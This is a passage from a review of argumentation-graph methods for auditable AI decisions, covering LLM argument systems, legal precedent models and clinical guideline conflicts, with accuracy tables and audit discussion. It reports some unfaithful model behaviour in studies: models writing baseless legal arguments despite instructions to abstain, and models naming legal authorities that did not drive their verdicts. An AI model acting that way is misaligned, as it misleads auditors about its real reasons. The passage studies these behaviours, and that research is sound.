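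A designer can also limit where a hint can enter. The scoring model can be shown only the arguments and not the file, although it then can't check whether the 48% is correct. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a different approach, a system called ArgEval. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds a scored graph for each treatment before the system receives any patient's case. For each patient, the system then extracts facts from the case description and removes the arguments that don't apply. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical region of the brain or the patient's score for everyday functioning is below 50.

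A colleague's opinion in the patient's file can't change those base scores, because the model set them earlier. The opinion could still distort the extracted facts, but a physician can check these against the file. Any bias in the original scoring would still affect every patient to whom the argument applies. A researcher couldn't detect that bias by planting hints in patients' files, and would have to plant them in the guidelines and rebuild the graphs.

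## Experiments on language models that decide through argument graphs

Researchers have mainly measured how often language models that build argument graphs get the final answer right. That accuracy isn't enough to answer any of the three audit questions. But many of the experiments also remove or replace one part of a system at a time, and the change in accuracy shows how much the answers depend on that part.

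### Four stages

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the work of such systems into four stages:

1. Build the graph. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, or takes them from documents, and marks which arguments attack or support which.
2. Score the arguments. A model usually supplies the base scores, though some systems give every argument 0.5 or apply a fixed order of priority.
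3. Compute the result. A fixed rule, such as DF-QuAD or grounded semantics, works out which arguments stand or how strong each one is.
4. Decide. Most systems apply another fixed rule, for instance "true" if the claim ends above 0.5. In others, a language model looks at the result and then gives the answer.

The third stage is the only one that never needs a model.

### Where ArgLLM's accuracy comes from

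Freedman and colleagues first posted their system, ArgLLM, in 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. A model carries out the first two stages, and fixed rules carry out the rest. The team tested ArgLLM on claims made from three sets of questions, on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical board exams. Each set has 500 claims, half of them true, so guessing would score 50%. The smallest graphs (depth one) contain the claim, one argument for it and one against it. Larger graphs (depth two) add a supporter and an attacker for each of those arguments.

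The table compares depth-one graphs with simpler ways of asking the same model. The first data column averages seven models over all three sets. The second shows results for GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, which the team ran only on the medical claims.

| How the model answered | Seven models, all claims | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| "True" or "false", asked directly | 66% | 85% |
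| A confidence from 0 to 100 | 66% | 82% |
| Chain of thought, then an answer | 68% | 85% |
| Graph, with the claim starting at the model's own confidence | 66% | 83% |
| Graph, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 60% | 74% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs about as well as a chain of thought. That is fair for the version in which the claim starts at the model's own confidence, but most of this version's accuracy seems to come from the starting score. As with the loan that started at 0.9, this score matters most and comes with no reasons. GPT-4o got 82% of the medical claims right just by stating a confidence. Adding two arguments raised this to 83%, about five more claims out of 500, and a second layer of arguments lowered it to 80%.

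With a neutral starting score, the decision depends only on the written arguments and their scores. GPT-4o still got 74% right, well above chance, so the arguments carry information. Some of that information may be the model's own opinion of the claim. The model scores each argument on how correct and convincing it is, so if it thinks a claim is false, it can give the supporting argument a low score. Choosing the neutral version for a cleaner record would have meant about 45 more wrong answers in 500.

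### When the argument scores are close to noise

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares ArgLLM's way of scoring arguments, which is to ask the model for a score, with three more elaborate methods. These have the model write ten versions of a text and measure how far the versions agree, on the theory that a model's answers are more consistent when its confidence is high. Asking for a score was best, or tied for best, in 25 of 36 combinations of model, claims and graph. The models were small and each combination ran only once, but asking also takes much less computation, so there is little reason to prefer the alternatives.

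One of the losing methods gave a result that matters more for auditing. It groups the ten versions by meaning and scores the argument by the number of different meanings. With a small model, Gemma 2, and a neutral starting score, this method got 51.6% of the claims about misconceptions right, so the argument scores were nearly useless. When the claim started at the model's own confidence, accuracy rose to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.2% the system reached with the better argument scores.

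An auditor should also ask for the accuracy with a neutral starting score, which shows whether the arguments contribute anything. Anyone who saw only the 74.6% would think the graph was working well.

The same effect appears in a system that Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, built from several models. Three small models write the arguments, the system combines them into one graph, and the stronger GPT-4o-mini scores them. Allowing GPT-4o-mini to score the claim too raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, far more than any other design choice. On the three sets of claims that Freedman and colleagues had made, the results were:

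| | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Depth-one graph, neutral starting score | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| Depth-two graph, GPT-4o-mini also scores the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The best graphs beat GPT-4o-mini alone on two of the three sets, so combining arguments can help. Ng and colleagues also tried merging similarly phrased arguments from different models, which lowered scores by less than one point on average. Since DF-QuAD counts repeated arguments twice, that small loss seems worth accepting for a more reliable record.

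### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues tested ArgLLM on material that already consists of arguments. Their six datasets contain 2,186 cases and include forum discussions, formal debates and Wikipedia editors' discussions about deleting articles. The task was to predict each outcome, for instance whether a reply changed the original poster's mind. ArgLLM was right in about 65% of cases, while the same language model was right in 74.4% when asked directly.

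Their own method for debates has the model write one argument from the standpoint of each person who actually spoke, using that person's statements. The model then gives separate scores to the argument and to its link. The claim starts at a probability from a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Han and colleagues then took these features away to see what each contributed. All the graphs in this table have depth two:

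| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, neutral starting score | 64.6% |
| Speakers' arguments, neutral starting score, one score for argument and link | 72.4% |
| Language model asked directly | 74.4% |
| Speakers' arguments, neutral starting score, separate scores | 74.8% |
| Speakers' arguments, decision model's starting score, one score for argument and link | 76.7% |
| Decision model asked directly | 77.0% |
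| Full method | 78.4% |

ArgLLM and the simplest version of the new method both use a neutral starting score and a single score for each argument and its link. The new method was almost eight points better, which suggests that starting from what people said helps a great deal. This is also better for an audit, because a reader can compare each argument with the transcript.

Adding the graph to the decision model raised accuracy by 1.4 points to 78.4%, or 31 more correct predictions out of 2,186. Replacing the decision model's probability with 0.5 lowered the full method's accuracy to 74.8%, below that of the decision model alone. Where the decision model was at least 80% confident, which was more than half the cases, adding the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. All of the net gain came from cases where the decision model was less confident.

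Han and colleagues also gave the finished graph, with all its scores, to a language model and asked it to decide. The model was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the calculation, which follows a fixed rule and was also easier to check.

A few links in the graph can change a verdict. One case concerned a debate on whether sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, which the side in favour won by gaining more of the audience. The decision model gave that outcome a probability of 0.385. Two arguments in the graph then questioned whether the opposing side's emotional anecdotes would win over undecided listeners. The claim ended at 0.526 with those two arguments and would have ended at 0.492 without them. An auditor can see that the prediction depended on a judgment about anecdotes and only just passed the threshold.

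### Finding the decisive argument

In ARGORA, a system that Jin and colleagues published in January 2026, several copies of a language model debate as experts. Each proposes an answer, and they then support or attack one another's reasoning. A coordinating model scores the arguments, and the system selects the answer with the highest final strength. ARGORA then automatically cuts the link from one argument at a time, recomputes the graph, and identifies which argument and which chain of arguments changed the result most.

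In the loan example, suppose the applicant answers the argument about her debts by pointing out that she has repaid the car loan. Approval then has a final strength of 0.855 under DF-QuAD. Without her answer it would be 0.575, and without her repayment history 0.43. Removing the debt argument would raise it to 0.925. Only the repayment history is decisive, because no other single deletion brings approval below 0.5, so an auditor with limited time should check it first.

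This method can miss the influence of two arguments when either would be enough alone, like the two medical tests that each ruled out the contraindication. If there were a second, equally strong argument about repayment, deleting either one would leave approval at 0.855, so the auditor would have to delete both together to see their effect. Jin and colleagues also present the measure as explaining only the calculation, not where the scores came from.

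Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three experts on seven sets of questions, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. ARGORA scored 88.2% on questions about misconceptions, against 82.4% for a majority vote of three separate attempts with a similar prompt. On medical questions the two methods tied at 81.2%. The team also compared the answer with the highest base score to the answer that won after the calculation. On six of the seven sets, the arguments corrected more answers than they made wrong. This is better evidence than overall accuracy that the arguments help, because it separates their effect from that of the base scores.

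ARGORA's outside judge can still override the graph by having the program delete a link. The program does this only if the judge's confidence in its answer is clearly higher than the graph's, and if the closer agreement with the judge outweighs the changes to the other scores.

ARGORA's overrides hardly affected accuracy. They reduced the number of correct answers by one out of 500 on one set, raised it by two out of 500 on another and by one out of 198 on a third, and left it unchanged on the other four. For so little benefit, it would be simpler to leave the graph unchanged and record the disagreement. ARGORA does at least list its overrides in an automatic report, so an auditor can find the cases in which the original graph gave a different answer.

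### Evidence from documents

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) checks a claim against documents by using retrieved passages as arguments. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then marks which passages agree or conflict with one another. The claim and all the passages start with a strength of 0.5, and quadratic energy semantics computes their final strengths.

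ArgRAG, using GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, judged 89.8% of public health claims correctly. The same model scored 83.8% without any passages and 67.0% when it read ten passages and answered directly, apparently because irrelevant or contradictory passages misled it. ArgRAG's graph doesn't include the model's stated confidence, so its accuracy can't come from that. A model that already believes a claim may be more likely to label a passage as supporting it, but a reader can check that label against the passage and couldn't check a confidence score given on its own.

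The record has a gap when the model labels every passage irrelevant. The system then prompts the model to answer without any evidence, and no argument explains that answer.

Han and colleagues couldn't reproduce the advantage with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three other datasets. With ten passages, their version of ArgRAG scored 68.7%, 62.3% and 79.5%, while the model scored 78.2%, 78.0% and 83.0% when it just read the passages and answered. Perhaps newer models are less easily misled by conflicting passages, which would leave fewer errors for the graph to correct. The datasets also differ, so this is only a guess.

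### When a model answers last

Han and colleagues developed another method, for evidence from documents, in which the language model answers after the graph calculation. A model first marks which passages contradict each other, and a decision model rates each passage's credibility. In every conflict, the more credible passage attacks the less credible one. The program computes the grounded extension, and the language model then receives all the passages, their ratings and a list of the accepted ones.

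One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news article's headline described a burn, but its text attributed the injury to a tear caused by vomiting. The text had a credibility rating of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. The language model answered "yes" when given only the passages, but correctly answered "no" when also given the ratings and the list.

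The record doesn't show whether the graph corrected the model. The model may have followed the list, or the ratings or a second pass through the article may have changed its answer. Nothing requires its answer to agree with the accepted passages. The answer to the first audit question is therefore "no", even though the calculation inside the system is exact. The graph has much the same status as a chain of thought, since both are text that the model processed before it answered.

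Han and colleagues' comparisons show only an average effect. On a dataset of conflicting web pages, accuracy was 78.2% with the passages alone and 80.3% with both the ratings and the list added. Adding only the ratings gave 78.5%, and adding only the list gave 76.7%. The list evidently influences the model, but its effect depends on whether the ratings are also in the prompt. An auditor could check whether the list mattered in a particular case by rerunning the model with one accepted passage marked as rejected, which is the editing test that Lanham and colleagues applied to chains of thought.

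The list often contains no information because the grounded extension included every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. Han and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses the graph only when it rejects something and otherwise lets the model answer from the passages. On the dataset with the fewest rejections, the graph had no effect on more than nine in ten answers. A company that described such a system as "based on formal argumentation" would mislead auditors.

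Letting the model make the final decision improved accuracy on some of this material. Han and colleagues also ran their debate method, in which a calculation decides, on the retrieved passages. With ten passages, the better version of the method in which the model decides scored 80.3% on the conflicting web pages, compared with 69.5% for the debate method. It also led by 80.5% to 76.4% on a second dataset, and both methods scored 84.0% on the third. Since the calculation was more accurate on debates, neither approach is more accurate in general, and a designer would have to measure how a computed decision affects accuracy on each task.

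### Critical questions as prompts

Some researchers use argumentation theory to improve a model's reasoning without building a graph. In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) have a model plan its reasoning as premises and conclusions, then answer eight questions about the plan, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the conclusion follows. If at least seven answers are positive, the model writes its reply. Otherwise it makes a new plan. After five failures the pass mark drops to five out of eight, and after ten the model uses its latest plan regardless.

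Castagna and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report better results than with an ordinary chain of thought on the reasoning and mathematics questions of a standard test. The answers have a weakness as an audit record because the same model writes and grades the plan. A log that kept only the final plan would also not show whether it passed on the first attempt or never passed.

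The eight questions are general ones about logic and leave out the questions about alternatives and side effects that Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach to arguments for action. Those would be more useful for deciding on a loan or a treatment. A model could write questions to suit the case, but Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected about 5,000 questions with human annotations, tested 11 models and found the task difficult.

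### Errors in extracting arguments

An argument graph built from a document can misrepresent what the document says. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a system that finds the statements in a text, picks out the main conclusion and works backwards to the reasons for and against it. The experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

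The system did well on 42 short textbook arguments averaging about 330 characters. It found the right conclusion in 92.5% of them, and 80.6% of the links between statements were correct, excluding texts in which it found too few of the statements to compare. At that rate, if errors were independent, a graph with six links would be entirely correct only about 27% of the time, so there would still be a lot to check.

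The system did much worse on longer texts. On student essays, it scored 33 out of 100 for finding the statements and less than 1 for finding the links between them, on a measure that penalises both omissions and false additions. A specialised system from 2022 had scored 85 and 56. The scoring exaggerates the failure, because a statement counted as found only if its boundaries matched the human annotation exactly, and any link to a mismatched statement also counted as wrong. But even when Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct statements, the system scored only 23 for links. On medical abstracts, which are shorter, it scored 52 for links with the statements supplied.

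The graphs also varied considerably from one run to the next. Vasileiou and colleagues point to a related problem reported by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that models handled the separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay well but did worse when they performed the steps in sequence, because mistakes in one step affected the next.

A single wrong label can matter more than a wrong score. If the model labelled the repayment history in the original loan example as an attack, approval would end at about 0.02 instead of 0.575. This is the easiest kind of error to catch, because anyone who reads "she has repaid earlier loans on time" can see that it should count in her favour. A missing argument is harder to spot, because the auditor has to go back to the document to find it. ArgEval, which builds its graphs from clinical guidelines, depends on someone making this check carefully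 before the system is used with patients.

### The models tested

Most of these results come from models that were already old by December 2026, and none of the experiments on ArgLLM, MArgE, ArgRAG or ARGORA used a model close to the strongest available then. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and many of the others were small models that researchers could run on their own hardware. Han and colleagues used a more recent model but turned off its step-by-step reasoning when it wrote arguments, labelled links and gave final answers.

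Stronger models would probably write and score arguments better, but they would also give better direct answers, so it isn't clear that the graphs would catch up. In one small comparison, using Freedman and colleagues' medical claims, direct answers improved from 74% with GPT-4o-mini to 85% with GPT-4o, while depth-one graphs with a neutral starting score improved from 62% to 74%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 11.

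## Tests against decided court cases

Most experiments on ArgLLM and similar systems scored only the systems' answers, not their reasons. Court judgments allow a stricter test because courts publish their reasons along with their decisions. Researchers can compare both a system's outcome and its reasons with the court's. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) points out that the losing side needs the reasons to appeal, and that a prediction without reasons does not help a judge.

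Judgments have drawbacks as test material. Judges write up the facts after deciding the case, partly to justify the decision, so a system that reads them may pick up hints of the outcome. The law also changes. Collenette and colleagues cite JURI Says, a machine-learning system that predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. It was right in 87.2% of cases in January 2021 but in only 48.9% that November.

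### Arguing from precedents

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO in the 1980s to model how American lawyers argue about trade secrets. Its successor, CATO, describes each case by its *factors*, typical patterns of fact that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26. For example, the plaintiff, who owns the secret, has a stronger case if they took security measures and a weaker one if they disclosed the secret during negotiations.

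A lawyer cites a precedent that shares factors with the new case and asks for the same outcome. The other side *distinguishes* the precedent by pointing to a difference that weakens the comparison. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) defines such a difference as either a factor favouring the precedent's winner that the new case lacks, or a factor in the new case favouring the precedent's loser that the precedent lacks.

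Suppose a manufacturer sues a former business partner for copying the design of a pump. There are two earlier cases, about a valve and a filter (all three are invented):

| Factor | Favours | Pump (new case) | Valve (plaintiff won) | Filter (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defendant knew the design was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
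| Defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | No | Yes | No |
| Owner disclosed the design in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others could work out the design from the product | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |

The argument then has three moves:

1. The manufacturer cites the valve case. That owner had also taken security measures, and won despite having disclosed the design in negotiations.
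2. The partner distinguishes the valve case, because that defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement and nobody could have worked out the design from the product. The partner then cites the filter case, which the defendant won and which shares both of the factors in the partner's favour.
3. The manufacturer distinguishes the filter case, because that owner had taken no security measures and that defendant didn't know the design was confidential.

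Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson restate CATO's reasoning as argumentation schemes with undercutting attacks, so the exchange can be drawn as a graph. If each distinction undercuts the step from a precedent to the new case, the unanswered distinctions defeat both citations, and the grounded extension supports neither outcome. A court would then find for the partner, because the manufacturer has the burden of proof. An auditor could derive that decision from the graph only if the record also included the rule about the burden.

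The manufacturer can reply to both distinctions. CATO groups factors under broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. If the agreement and the partner's knowledge both count towards that concern, the manufacturer can *downplay* the missing agreement by pointing out that the partner knew anyway. To answer the other distinction, it can cite a real precedent, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, in which an Alabama court noted that courts had protected secrets that competent rivals could easily duplicate. Collenette and colleagues read this as a preference for the plaintiff's security measures over the possibility of reverse engineering. If both replies succeed, the citation of the valve case stands and the manufacturer wins.

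A precedent like *Mason* ranks factors much as an audience ranks values, but the ranking comes from a published decision rather than from the system's designer. This makes it much harder for the designer to choose a ranking that gives a preferred result.

### A model of the right to a fair trial

Collenette and colleagues applied the ANGELIC method, which a law firm has also used, to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. ANGELIC arranges a body of law as a hierarchy with the verdict at the top, then issues, then factors, then questions of fact. Whether a node holds depends only on the nodes directly below it and a condition written for that node, such as "all of these" or "either of these". Dung's rule, which accepts an argument if none of its attackers is accepted, is one such condition. Because each condition is local, someone can update one part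 of the model after a new ruling without changing the rest.

The team wrote the model from the Court's guides for lawyers, with help from a legal expert, and didn't train it on past cases. The verdict depends on five issues, including whether the hearing was fair and public and whether the court presumed the defendant innocent. The issues break down into 35 questions, which a lawyer who knows the case has to answer.

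For the main test, the team transcribed the factors of 30 judgments by hand. The Court had found a violation in 15 of them, and the program matched the Court's decision in 29 of the 30. It also matched the decisions in all ten cases from a test of an earlier version, and the paper gives the overall accuracy as 97% on 40 cases. One case, *Khanustaranov v. Russia*, appears in both sets, so there were only 39 distinct cases. Matching 29 out of 30 is impressive, but with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 83%.

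Collenette and colleagues compare this with a machine-learning system that got 84% of 80 Article 6 cases right. The two are not directly comparable, because the machine-learning system worked from the text of the judgment without a person picking out the factors. One of the 35 questions is whether the case took a reasonable time. Someone who answers it from the finished judgment is copying the Court's own finding, possibly on the main point in dispute. The test therefore shows that the model combines findings as the Court does, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the program would perform before a judgment exists.

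The program's one error was in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, where it missed a violation that the Court found. The team traced the error to a single entry, f10, which recorded that the government had caused no unreasonable delay. That entry feeds into the node on whether the case took a reasonable time, which feeds into the node on whether the hearing was fair and public, which feeds into the verdict. Removing f10 corrects the verdict without changing the rest of the model. Nobody could have located the mistake so precisely in a neural network.

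The published model also contains an inconsistency that an outsider can find by reading it. The table words f10 as a question about whether the government caused any unreasonable delays, but the program treats the presence of f10 as meaning there were none. Someone who answered the question literally would record the opposite of what they meant. It isn't clear whether this contributed to the mistake in *Karanović*.

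The team scored only the verdicts. A trial can violate Article 6 in many ways, so the program's verdict would have counted as correct even if it rested on a missing interpreter and the Court's rested on a delay. The program prints its reasons and the Court publishes its own, so someone could still compare them.

Fourteen lawyers who work with the Court reviewed a second program, which addresses whether the Court will admit an application. Most agreed that its explanations justified its recommendations, though one could see which rule the program had applied but not why the rule was right, and wanted references to the key cases.

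Transcribing factors by hand is slow. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, trained models to assign them instead. This would save time but make assigning factors the opaque step, and *Karanović* shows that one wrong factor can be enough to change a verdict.

### High accuracy with the wrong rule

A system can match nearly every decision and still miss part of the law. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) demonstrated this in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* with artificial cases, for which they knew the exact rule behind every outcome.

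Their first rule came from a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon. A person can claim a benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital if six conditions hold. The claimant must:

- be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men);
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be married to the patient;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have less than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

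Steging and colleagues trained small neural networks on such cases, half of them eligible. They then built special tests in which every condition was met except possibly one, so that this condition alone decided the outcome. The table gives the results for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Only age and sex decide | Only distance and type of patient decide |
|---|---|---|---|
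| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, with each ineligible claimant failing exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The network in the top row was right 99% of the time but had learned almost nothing about two of the six conditions. It could still score this high because ineligible claimants in the ordinary data failed about four conditions each, so checking only four of the six would have classified almost 99% of the cases correctly. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little, but data designed around the conditions nearly solved the problem.

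The same thing happened with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. These rules reduce to ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. One condition for having to pay is that the act can be imputed to the person, for instance because they were at fault. When only this condition failed, the person didn't have to pay and the correct output was 0, but the networks with three hidden layers gave 0.875 on average, close to the output for having to pay.

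Accuracy on past decisions is weak evidence about a system's reasons, even when it is close to 100%. A lending system could match nearly all of a bank's past decisions while ignoring the exception for people who have just started a permanent job, because few refusals would depend on that exception alone. Steging and colleagues propose testing each condition separately once overall accuracy is high enough. This requires someone who knows the conditions, and real case law seldom supplies a complete list. A reader can look up whether an ANGELIC model includes a particular condition.

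### Justifying a prediction with precedents

If the system will remain a neural network, another option is to construct arguments for its output afterwards. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) proposes doing this with the moves lawyers use. The method treats the network's training data as a collection of decided cases. It cites a similar case with the same outcome, lists the differences and counterexamples an opponent could raise, and looks for replies. These moves form a graph of the kind Dung defined, and the method searches this graph for a way to defend the citation.

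Suppose a bank's network refuses an applicant who spends 48% of her income on debt and has missed two payments. The training data include a refused applicant with the same income who spent 46% of it on debt and had missed one payment. The new applicant is worse on both counts, so if the earlier refusal was right, this one is too. But if she has been in her job longer than the earlier applicant, she can distinguish her case on that ground, and the bank needs a reply.

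The precedent serves to justify the refusal but does not explain how the network reached it, so the answer to the second audit question is "no" by design. Prakken and Ratsma argue that the approach is natural because the inputs to a machine-learning system can be seen as cases. They also expect it to work outside law, for loans or hiring, as long as there are only two possible outcomes and each feature tends to favour one of them.

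The method doesn't need access to the inside of the network. It gives the applicant something she can dispute, and an output that no precedent can support deserves review. But the method inherits the faults of past decisions. If the bank used to refuse too many applicants from one group, the training data will contain many precedents for refusing another applicant from that group.

Past decisions can also contradict each other, for example when a bank approved one applicant and refused another who was better in every respect. The two decisions can then serve as precedents for opposite results. Later versions of the method give some precedents more authority than others, rather than deleting cases until the rest agree, which would hide the inconsistency from an auditor. The record then has to include how much authority each precedent had and why.

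### Language models that argue from cases

Language models could find the factors in a text, which Collenette and colleagues did by hand. They do this well on simple material. Zhang and Ashley had one model write passages of two to four sentences, each built around a single CATO factor, and had another label them. They discarded passages in which the models couldn't confirm the intended factor. When people checked 220 of the remaining passages, they agreed with the labels on 217. This is close to a best case, because of the filtering and because real judgments are longer and mix several factors.

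Zhang and Ashley also examined the internal activity of three small models. A simple classifier could use this activity to detect almost perfectly whether a passage contained a given factor. A classifier that used only the words in the passage did almost as well, so the result may reflect vocabulary more than any grasp of the legal idea. The method may therefore be unreliable for checking whether a model has registered a fact that it leaves out of its reasons. The result also doesn't show that the models would use the factor in a decision.

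Writing the arguments is harder. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models a new case and two precedents, each described as a list of factors, and asked for an argument in three moves. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted every factor mentioned in each argument so that a program could compare them with the lists.

When an argument was possible, the models scored over 90% for avoiding invented factors. The score is 1 minus the ratio of invented factors to the total number of factors in all three cases. If the cases contain 12 factors, an argument with one invented factor still scores 92%, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten arguments contained no invented factors. The models also often left out factors they could have used.

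The worst results came from cases that had no factors in common with the precedents. The models had instructions to stop in such cases, but most of them wrote an argument anyway. For an auditor this may be worse than an occasional invented factor, because the argument looks like any other and the auditor has to compare the lists of factors to discover that it has no basis. A short program could compare the lists before the model writes anything.

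In *Thinking Longer*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can tell which distinctions matter. A distinction is *significant* if nothing else in the new case makes up for it. More exactly, a lawyer can emphasise it, because the new case has no other support for some broader concern, and the other side can't downplay it under any concern. Five reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 253 problems of each type, with four factors in each case:

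| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Find all the distinctions | 100% |
| Say whether a given distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed | 65% to 92% |
| Find all the significant distinctions | 11% to 34% |

An answer to the last task counted only if the whole list was correct, so the models might have scored higher on a more lenient measure. In one error typical of reasoning with a hierarchy, GPT-OSS-120B called a distinction significant because it overlooked another factor that supported the same concern by a different route. On the middle task, GPT-5 wrote about 45% more reasoning when it was wrong than when it was right.

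Newer models would probably do better, but the correct answers in this experiment came from a program that applied the definitions and made no mistakes on any of the three tasks. If a system already has the factors and the hierarchy, there is little reason to use a language model for this part.

A model can name the right precedent or statute even if it didn't affect the decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tests for this by asking seven open-weight models to decide cases and name the legal authority they relied on, then replacing the authority with an unrelated one while keeping the facts the same. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters. The model is first asked whether this violates the right to private life, and then whether it violates the ban on torture.

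The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. After the swap, the verdict changed in 30% to 77% of cases across the human rights cases and a set of US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and the set. Some of the unchanged verdicts were legitimate, since two different laws can lead to the same result, so Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at questions about nondisclosure agreements where the correct answer changed with the clause. The models changed their answers to only 50% to 67% of these questions. With only 12 cases per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but a model that followed the clause it named should have changed its answer nearly every time.

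## Tests on simulated patients and clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines set out which treatment suits which patient and why, so researchers can use them as a published standard for assessing medical advice, much as they use court judgments for legal decisions. Researchers were also studying how doctors use computer-generated arguments long before language models could produce them.

### Doctors who could read the reasons

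In the 1990s, John Fox headed a laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London that built programs to help doctors choose treatments by weighing the arguments for and against each option. One of these programs, CAPSULE, suggested drugs to general practitioners. Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, tested whether it improved their prescribing, and whether showing its reasons made a difference. (Robert Walton, the first author, is a doctor, not the philosopher Douglas Walton.)

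The team took 40 cases from the notes of patients at one health centre. Five experts ranked the treatments for each case, and the programmers gave CAPSULE 800 facts, which let it reproduce the experts' choices exactly. Then 42 general practitioners in Oxfordshire each prescribed for 36 cases. They had an alphabetical list of drugs for 12 cases, a short list in the experts' order for another 12, and the same short list for the remaining 12, with reasons they could see by pressing a key. One reason was that a drug was generic and recommended by the national formulary, but relatively expensive.

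| Median result | Alphabetical list | Ranked list | Ranked list with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the doctor ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Agreement with the experts, out of 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The ranked list clearly helped, but the reasons added no measurable benefit. Seventeen of the 42 doctors never opened them. Of the 41 doctors interviewed, 22 said the system helped them choose treatments, but only five found the reasons helpful.

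A mistake in the mix of cases makes the comparison between the two ranked lists less reliable. One set made up two thirds of the cases that doctors saw with reasons, but only a sixth of those they saw under each of the other conditions. After further analysis, Walton and colleagues concluded that this had not biased the result.

For an auditor, a bigger limitation is that CAPSULE never gave bad advice by the experiment's standard. It reproduced the experts' choices, and the team scored doctors on their agreement with the same experts, so a doctor could do well by always picking CAPSULE's top drug. Reasons are most useful when a reader has to decide whether to reject a recommendation, and this experiment never required that. The experiment does suggest that busy doctors won't read reasons just because they are available.

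Walton and colleagues found that they couldn't reproduce the experts' choices without knowing which drug the patient preferred and how well it had worked before. General practitioners' computers recorded neither. A log drawn from those computers would therefore have lacked some of the facts on which the prescription depended.

### When guidelines clash

A guideline usually covers one disease, but many patients have several, and the treatment for one can make another worse. *Assumption-based argumentation* handles these conflicts by treating each recommendation as something to follow unless an argument defeats it. Čyras and Oliveira (2019), in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, added the patient's preferences and the clinician's goals.

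Their main example merges guidelines on breast cancer and high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and a high temperature, and four recommendations apply:

- **Standard**: do standard exercise, which reduces pain and fatigue.
- **Light**: do low-intensity exercise, which also reduces pain and fatigue.
- **Rest**: don't exercise, because exercise raises body temperature.
- **Avoid strain**: don't do high-intensity exercise, because it raises blood pressure.

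The method resolves the clash in four steps:

1. It looks up which recommendations contradict each other. Rest contradicts both Standard and Light, and Avoid strain contradicts Standard. The two recommendations in each pair attack each other.
2. It applies the patient's preferences. This patient cares more about avoiding high-intensity exercise than about any of the other advice, so Standard can't defeat Avoid strain. The method reverses that attack, which leaves Avoid strain attacking Standard.
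3. It finds the preferred extensions. There are two, {Light, Avoid strain} and {Rest, Avoid strain}.
4. It compares the goals that each extension achieves. The clinician has put reducing pain first and not raising blood pressure second, ahead of fatigue and temperature. Both extensions protect blood pressure, but only the one with Light reduces pain, so the patient should do light exercise.

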